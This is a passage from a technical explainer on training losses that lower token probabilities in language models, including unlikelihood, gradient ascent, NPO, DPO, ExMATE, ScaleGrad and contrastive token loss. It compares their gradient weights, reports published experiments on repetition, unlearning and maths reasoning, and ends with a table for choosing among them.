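Rising entropy can accompany a training collapse, but some rise is normal with unlikelihood loss because it pushes hardest on probable tokens. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that in reinforcement learning, suppressing improbable tokens lowers entropy. When the experimenters restricted those updates, entropy rose and training collapsed. In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, higher entropy was the goal, and the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the penalty began reinforcement learning with higher entropy than the conventionally trained one.

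Measuring perplexity at only one sequence length can miss damage to the model. A contrastive loss that Jiang and colleagues propose as an alternative raised perplexity from 18.0 to 18.7 on 512-token sequences, but from 26.0 to 64.0 on 50-token sequences.

The measurements below are most informative when taken on a fixed set of texts outside the training data and compared with the same measurements from a run with alpha set to zero.

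| Quantity | Warning sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per position, and how often they include the ground-truth token | Sudden jumps, or any ground-truth token on the list | A fault in the mask, such as padding, special tokens or a neighbouring document |
| Share of penalties that are infinite, not a number or at a clamp's floor | Anything above zero | Compute the penalty from the log odds in 32-bit precision |
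| Perplexity on short and long contexts | A steady rise over the run with alpha at zero | Alpha is too large, or the candidates are often correct |
| Average p* where there are candidates, and where there are none | A fall only where there are candidates | Displacement, or candidates that are correct in similar contexts |
| Average probability of the candidates | No fall | A clamp, a bounded penalty on near-certain tokens, or a stronger candidate at the same position |
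| The tokens that receive the most total penalty | Commas, common words, closing markers | The labels cover too much; narrow them or add a gate |
| The unmarked tokens that gain the most probability | Other wrong answers, or opposites of the right one | Mark them too, or supply the correct token at that position |
| Divergence from the starting model | Swings or fast growth while the penalty falls | Drift; add an anchor or more likelihood updates, or lower the learning rate |
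| Entropy, together with task accuracy | A sharp rise as accuracy falls, or a sharp fall | Too much pressure on confident tokens in the first case, squeezing in the second |
| Gradient size of each term separately | The penalty's gradient far exceeds the likelihood term's | Lower alpha, or penalise fewer tokens |
| Greedy samples: identical neighbouring tokens, and outputs that reach the length limit | A rise after an initial improvement | The learning rate is too high for sequence-level training |

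## Other ways to lower a token's probability

Several other losses lower the probability of chosen tokens. Many of them change the logits in the same proportions as unlikelihood loss and differ only in the size of the change at each token probability, so we can compare them by a single number, the weight.

### The weight on log p_neg

The gradient of log p_neg with respect to the logits is 1 − p_neg for the candidate and −p_i for any other token i. A penalty with weight w moves the logits in the opposite direction, lowering the candidate's logit by w(1 − p_neg) and raising every other logit by w p_i.

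The simplest penalty adds log p_neg to the loss, so its weight is always 1. Researchers call this gradient ascent, because it climbs the likelihood loss −log p_neg that ordinary training would descend. Unlikelihood has weight p_neg/(1 − p_neg), the candidate's odds, and a penalty on p_neg itself has weight p_neg. The table shows how far each one lowers the candidate's logit per unit of step size:

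| p_neg | Gradient ascent, 1 − p | Unlikelihood, p | Penalty on p itself, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.090 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.010 |

At 0.9, unlikelihood pushes nine times as hard as ascent. At 0.001, ascent pushes about a thousand times as hard as unlikelihood.

Gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability of tokens that are already improbable because log p has no lower bound. Cutting a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers the ascent loss by 2.3, as much as cutting it from 1 to 0.1, but lowers the unlikelihood term by only 0.0009. Since all contexts share the same weights, ascent's large and nearly useless updates for these tokens can damage other predictions.

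The two penalties also differ in where training ends. Take a candidate that is correct in a fraction q of cases and penalised in the rest, with the same assumptions as in the analysis of alpha. With ascent, the average combined loss is

−[q − α(1 − q)] log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) + constant,

which is lowest when p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) − α. Unlikelihood divides the true odds by 1 + α, whereas ascent subtracts α from them. With α = 1:

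| True frequency q | Final p, unlikelihood | Final p, ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | Falls towards 0 without end |

If the chosen tokens were earlier words, ascent would push the probability of every repeat that is correct half the time or less to zero. But it does less harm than unlikelihood to words that are nearly always right. In the earlier example, "of" always follows "a glass" and a quarter of the sentences carry a bad label. Good sentences raise the logit of "of" by 1 − p and bad ones lower it by α(1 − p), so at α = 1 the probability of "of" rises to 1. Unlikelihood leaves it at 0.75. If more than half of the sentences were bad, ascent would lower it to zero.

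### Negative training

*Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019) is an early use of ascent on language models. He and Glass worked with small recurrent networks trained on three collections of conversations, and wanted to stop them producing malicious replies such as "you are stupid". They listed 500 such replies and searched for inputs that would trigger them. They called it a hit when the model gave a listed reply at least the per-word probability it typically gave real replies.

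For each hit, training alternated a step down on the log-probability of the malicious reply with a step up on an ordinary one. It stopped when the reply no longer counted as a hit, which gave ascent the end point that its loss lacks. He and Glass then tested the models on 500 malicious replies that were not on the training list:

| Data | Hits before | Hits after | Hits after, with 2,000 paraphrases added | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Perplexity with paraphrases |
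|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 12.6% | 2.0% | 0% | 59.5 | 60.4 | 62.1 |
| Switchboard | 27.6% | 13.4% | 2.6% | 42.8 | 42.9 | 43.5 |
| OpenSubtitles | 36.6% | 12.2% | 6.0% | 70.8 | 77.9 | 74.1 |

The penalty generalised to similar sentences, and adding paraphrases helped a lot. Perplexity hardly changed on two of the collections but rose 10 percent on the third before the paraphrases were added.

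The penalty also sometimes made common words in the malicious list, such as "you" and "are", improbable in ordinary text, especially when the likelihood term had a small weight. This fits the formula above, because dividing the likelihood term by ten has the same effect on the balance as multiplying α by ten. He and Glass therefore exempted six common words and the end-of-sentence marker from the penalty.

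In another experiment, they penalised replies that the model gave too often, such as "I don't know". These replies all contained the end marker, so it was penalised too, and the model began to write long, ungrammatical replies. Cutting the marker's penalty to a tenth solved this, but removing the penalty made replies extremely short. On Switchboard, the share of the most frequent reply fell from 37.4 to 9.8 percent, close to the 10.0 percent in human conversation, and perplexity rose from 42.8 to 44.3.

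### Negative preference optimisation

Gradient ascent is now common in unlearning, where a developer wants a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain texts. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes methods based on gradient ascent and descent as the most direct and widely used approach.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that gradient ascent can fail badly. They tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget some of the 200 invented authors in TOFU, a benchmark of question-and-answer pairs. When the target was 1 percent of the data, forgetting was best at the sixth gradient step and then deteriorated sharply. After longer training, a model asked for the first president of the United States answered "narr narr narr".

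Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), lowers the weight as forgetting proceeds. The loss for one unwanted answer is

(2/β) log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β),

where π is the probability of the whole answer, π_ref is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a setting. The weight is

2π^β/(π^β + π_ref^β).

NPO's weight starts at 1, the same as in gradient ascent, and shrinks as the answer becomes less probable than at the start. If training has halved the probability of every token in a 50-token answer, the weight is 0.06 with β = 0.1 and practically zero with β = 1. As β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent. For logistic regression, a simplified case, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the starting parameters grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO.

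The NPO weight depends on how far an answer's probability has fallen, whereas the unlikelihood weight depends on a token's current probability. For a one-token answer that starts at a probability of 0.001, the first step lowers the logit by 0.999 with NPO and by 0.001 with unlikelihood. For one that starts at 0.99, the first step lowers it by 0.01 with NPO and by 0.99 with unlikelihood. NPO is therefore slow to break a repetition loop, where the wrong tokens are nearly certain.

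On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues compared each model with one trained from scratch without the forgotten authors, and counted forgetting as meaningful if a statistical test gave a p-value above 0.05. When 10 percent of the data had to be forgotten, NPO combined with likelihood training on the remaining data was the only method that passed this test while keeping most of the model's other abilities. It also passed at 50 and 90 percent when they gave the remaining data more weight. Up to a point, likelihood training on the remaining data improved both forgetting and general ability.

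*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) also finds that NPO forgets less strongly than ascent but preserves the model better. When training also includes text to retain, the gradients for forgetting and retaining can conflict, according to *SoK* (2025). One response is NGDiff, a variant of ascent with an automatic learning rate. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that NGDiff kept 40 percent more of the model's utility on TOFU than the standard mixture of ascent and likelihood training. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes SimNPO, which drops NPO's frozen copy of the model and normalises for answer length.

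An output that counts as a success in unlearning can be a failure in other uses. One invented author's parents were an occupational therapist and a meteorologist. After NPO, the model generated a fluent answer that they were a blacksmith and a midwife. A model never trained on text about the author might well give a similar answer, but a false answer is no use to someone trying to correct a factual error.

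### Direct preference optimisation

If a better answer is available, direct preference optimisation (DPO) can tie the penalty to it. Write π_w for the probability of the preferred answer and π_l for that of the rejected one. In the form that Zhang and colleagues give, the weight is

σ(β log(π_l/π_ref,l) − β log(π_w/π_ref,w)),

where σ is the sigmoid function and each π_ref is the starting model's probability for the same answer. The weight starts at 0.5 and multiplies both a push down on log π_l and an equal push up on log π_w. Both pushes fade as the gap between the answers widens.

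Suppose DPO trains on a preferred answer, "take two tablets with a glass of water", and a rejected one that has "bottles" in place of "tablets". The updates for "take two" cancel exactly because the tokens and their contexts are the same in both answers. At the next position, DPO raises the logit of "tablets" by the weight, lowers that of "bottles" by the same amount and leaves every other logit unchanged. Unlikelihood training on the whole rejected answer would also have penalised "take" and "two". But DPO doesn't confine the penalty to the error either, because it lowers the probability of "with a glass of water" after "bottles" while raising it after "tablets".

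DPO rewards only the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so both can lose probability, as described earlier under displacement. In unlearning, the preferred answer is often "I don't know", and *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that the model may then overuse it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the DPO model answered that it did not know who the first president was, even though its training had included text it was meant to retain.

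### ExMATE

Tuan and Wang compared unlikelihood and DPO with ExMATE (exponential maximising average treatment effect), a loss they had introduced with others in 2023. ExMATE adds a penalty on the geometric mean of the token probabilities in a bad text to the likelihood term. For a single token, this penalty is α p_neg, the penalty on p itself.

Under the combined loss, the logit of a token i that is neither correct nor penalised changes by −p_i + α p_i p_neg, which is never positive when α is at most 1. In the first worked example, where "bottles" has probability 0.6, the logit of "pills" falls by 0.06 under ExMATE and rises by 0.075 under unlikelihood.

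ExMATE also suppresses words that good and bad texts share less than unlikelihood does. At α = 1, the probability of a token that is equally right in both settles at 0.5 under unlikelihood, because the two terms balance there. Under ExMATE, the probability goes to 1 because the likelihood term always outweighs the other term.

Tuan and Wang tested the losses on two kinds of data. They fine-tuned T5 models of up to 738 million parameters on CausalDialogue, which pairs the same reply with a right and a slightly wrong context. They used Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Anthropic HH-RLHF, which pairs preferred and rejected replies to the same conversation. They measured perplexity and "agility", the probability of the good example minus that of the bad one.

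| Loss | CausalDialogue | Anthropic HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | Higher agility, but worse perplexity than likelihood training | Close to likelihood training |
| DPO | Almost no agility, poor perplexity | Highest agility, much worse perplexity |
| ExMATE | Second-highest agility, better perplexity than likelihood training | Second-highest agility by a small margin, lowest perplexity |

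Agility subtracts the probabilities of whole replies. A 20-token reply with probability 0.5 per token has a total probability of about one in a million, so a few short replies can dominate the average. ExMATE did less well when GPT-4 judged generated replies. It beat DPO by 47 to 40 percent, but lost by 32 to 36 percent to ordinary fine-tuning followed by DPO. ExMATE followed by DPO beat ordinary fine-tuning followed by DPO by 56 to 38 percent. These comparisons did not include unlikelihood, so they don't show whether it or ExMATE produces better text.

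### Learning only from wrong solutions

Reinforcement learning on maths problems usually rewards correct solutions and penalises wrong ones. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models on each half separately. For a wrong solution, they give the update direction as

- −π_y(1 − π_y) for the token y that the model wrote,
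- +π_v π_y for every other token v.

The weight here is again p. Their experiments used a slightly different loss, which penalised the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the solution. When the two probabilities are equal, the weight is 1, as in ascent. But the model samples a token with probability p only a fraction p of the time, so on average the token's own penalties still lower its logit in proportion to p(1 − p). The loss stops penalising the token once the ratio is below 0.8.

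They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems. The table gives the share of test problems that the model solved in one attempt or in at least one of 256:

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
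| Both, with GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, correct ones at weight 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Penalising wrong solutions gave most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy without the loss of variety that came from rewarding correct ones. The AIME figures for 256 attempts are somewhat uncertain, because the contest has only 30 problems and a gap of 6.6 points is a difference of two problems.

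The penalty can only redistribute probability among solution steps that are already fairly likely under the model, so it works only if the model sometimes produces the right step. Zhu and colleagues used only Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics. In their experiments, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of training steps on wrong solutions alone, but not when they added correct solutions at a tenth of the weight.

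Unlikelihood training on every token of wrong solutions did not help in the earlier experiments with an alpha of 0.0001. Such solutions contain many harmless tokens that the model gives a high probability. If a token has a probability of 0.99, unlikelihood pushes it down by 0.99, while negative reinforcement pushes it down by at most 0.01. This is a good reason to prefer negative reinforcement for whole solutions, though the experiments also differed in other ways. For example, the unlikelihood runs used a fixed set of solutions, whereas Zhu and colleagues kept drawing new ones from the model.

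### ScaleGrad

Alongside their objection to unlikelihood's gradient, Lin and colleagues proposed ScaleGrad, which aims to reduce repetition without an explicit penalty. At each position in the training text, it multiplies the probability of every token that has not yet occurred by a factor γ between 0 and 1, rescales all the probabilities to sum to one, and computes the ordinary likelihood loss. To compensate, the model has to give new tokens more probability. Generation uses the unscaled probabilities.

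Writing out the logarithm shows that there is a penalty after all. If M is the total probability of all tokens that have already occurred, the ScaleGrad loss equals, up to a constant,

−log p* + log(γ + (1 − γ)M).

With a single earlier token of probability p, the weight is (1 − γ)p/(γ + (1 − γ)p). At γ = 0.2, this weight lowers the token's logit by 0.004 when p is 0.001, by 0.33 when p is 0.5, and by 0.08 when p is 0.9.

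ScaleGrad training converges when the rescaled probabilities match the true frequencies. The model's odds that the next token is an earlier one are then γ times the true odds, so for one candidate, γ = 0.5 has the same final effect as unlikelihood with α = 1. ScaleGrad treats the earlier tokens as a group and keeps their proportions to one another. In the example where the next token is always "Anna" or "Ben", each name keeps its correct probability of 0.5 at any γ, whereas unlikelihood moves probability to nonsense tokens once α exceeds 1. ScaleGrad also avoids the reversal, because it lowers the logit of every wrong token.

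In their GPT-2 experiment, Lin and colleagues measured the following on the test set:

| Training | Perplexity | Repeated three-word runs | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 13.24 | 0.424 | 16,800 |
| Token-level unlikelihood, α = 1 | 16.06 | 0.291 | 19,100 |
| ScaleGrad, γ = 0.2 | 14.20 | 0.143 | 22,300 |
| Human text | – | 0.037 | 27,600 |

ScaleGrad left half as much repetition as unlikelihood did and raised perplexity about a third as much. With γ = 0.2 for ScaleGrad and α = 0.5 for unlikelihood, the two models had about the same perplexity, but the ScaleGrad model's top predictions repeated recent tokens roughly 4 percentage points less often. Two judges read continuations of 100 prefixes and preferred ScaleGrad to unlikelihood 70.5 percent of the time.

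The derivation does not explain the lower perplexity. By the formula for one candidate, γ = 0.2 should distort the odds as much as α = 4. Lin and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation perplexity, so training may have stopped well before the full distortion appeared. On news text outside the training data, ScaleGrad's perplexity was 40.7, almost equal to unlikelihood's 41.2.

ScaleGrad also beat unlikelihood on the image descriptions, with an overlap score of 19.4, or 24.6 when repeated token sequences were blocked during generation. With this blocking, ScaleGrad still improved on ordinary training, but unlikelihood did not. Lin and colleagues did not compare ScaleGrad with sequence-level unlikelihood, which reduces loops far more than the token-level form.

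### The contrastive token loss

Jiang and colleagues did make that comparison. Their contrastive token loss compares the logit z* of the ground-truth token directly with the logits z_c of the candidates:

log(1 + Σ exp(z_c − z*)).

They add it to the likelihood term. Its update raises the ground-truth logit by Σp_c/(p* + Σp_c), lowers each candidate's logit by p_c/(p* + Σp_c), and leaves all other logits alone. With one candidate, it is the DPO loss for one-token answers with β = 1 and no reference model. In the headache example with "bottles" at 0.6, the penalties alone move the logits as follows:

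| Token | Probability | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Contrastive token loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tablets (ground truth) | 0.20 | +0.200 | +0.300 | +0.750 |
| bottles (candidate) | 0.60 | −0.400 | −0.600 | −0.750 |
| pills | 0.15 | +0.150 | +0.225 | 0 |
| spoons | 0.05 | +0.050 | +0.075 | 0 |

The candidates were the previous 60 tokens, and Jiang and colleagues applied the loss only to the first 150 positions of each training sequence, because longer sequences hurt perplexity substantially. These are their results for the small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia articles:

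| Training | Repeated 4-grams, greedy | Repeated 4-grams, beam | Distinct words, greedy | Perplexity, 512 tokens | Perplexity, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 50.9% | 61.7% | 12,800 | 18.0 | 26.0 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 33.9% | 44.8% | 14,100 | 18.9 | 26.6 |
| Token-level, then sequence-level unlikelihood | 14.4% | 10.4% | 14,400 | 18.9 | 27.4 |
| Contrastive token loss | 0.8% | 3.8% | 22,800 | 18.7 | 64.0 |
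| Human text | 1.1% | 1.1% | 19,000 | – | – |

The contrastive loss almost eliminated repetition. Jiang and colleagues attribute its high perplexity on 50-token sequences to the difference in length between training and test sequences. The 150-position limit probably matters too, because it covers every position of a 50-token test sequence but less than a third of a 512-token one.

The formula suggests a further cause. The contrastive loss lowers a candidate's logit by an amount that depends on its probability relative to that of the correct word, so it lowers a common word's logit sharply whenever the correct word is rare. Suppose "the" has occurred recently and should have probability 0.1, and 900 rarer words share the rest equally. When the model gives "the" 0.1 and the correct word 0.001, the contrastive loss lowers the logit of "the" by 0.99, compared with 0.1 for unlikelihood. If training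 could set the logits freely, "the" would end at a probability of about 0.00014, below each of the rare words. Unlikelihood with α = 1 would leave it at 0.05. The generated text shows signs of this overcorrection, since 22 percent of its single words were repeats, compared with 30 percent in human text.

Jiang and colleagues excluded repetitive text from the comparison by removing every pair in which either continuation had more than 5 percent repeated 4-grams. In the remaining pairs, readers preferred the contrastive loss's continuations to unlikelihood's by 48 to 43 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

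Both this comparison and the one for ScaleGrad come from the inventors of the competing method, and both test GPT-2 on continuing text. They are decent evidence that token-level unlikelihood is a weak remedy for repetition, but they provide little evidence of how the methods rank on current models or on faults other than repetition.

### Choosing a method

The tool-call experiments described earlier are a more recent direct comparison, in which unlikelihood did more damage than NPO. The penalties applied to whole calls, and unlikelihood acts most strongly on the predictable tokens that good and bad calls share.

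Zhang and colleagues did not include unlikelihood in their unlearning tests. The weights suggest that it would quickly lower the probability of memorised answers and avoid the collapse caused by gradient ascent, because its gradient shrinks as a token becomes improbable. It would also lower the probability of harmless phrases such as "the author's name is", so training would need to include text that the model should retain.

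The choice of method often depends on how much labelling it requires. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) explains that, in unlearning, plain gradient ascent needs only the text to forget, while combining it with likelihood training also requires text to retain. DPO needs a preferred answer for every rejected one.

| Method | Data it needs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
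| Unlikelihood | Ordinary training text and individually marked bad tokens | The labels are precise, especially if the model is confident in its errors, as in repetition loops |
| Gradient ascent | Bad texts, and in practice good texts too | Short runs with a clear test for when to stop |
| NPO | Bad answers, a frozen copy of the model and, preferably, text to retain | Unlearning, or unwanted answers with no better answer to offer |
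| DPO | A preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt, and usually a frozen copy of the model | A better answer exists and its own probability need not rise |
| ExMATE | Good and bad texts | Whole texts carry the labels, and good and bad ones share many words |
| Negative reinforcement | Problems with an automatic check, and fresh attempts by the model | Reasoning tasks that the model already solves some of the time |
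| ScaleGrad | Ordinary training text | Repetition, when generating text during training is too expensive |
| Contrastive token loss | Ordinary training text | Severe repetition in long texts, if perplexity on short ones is acceptable |
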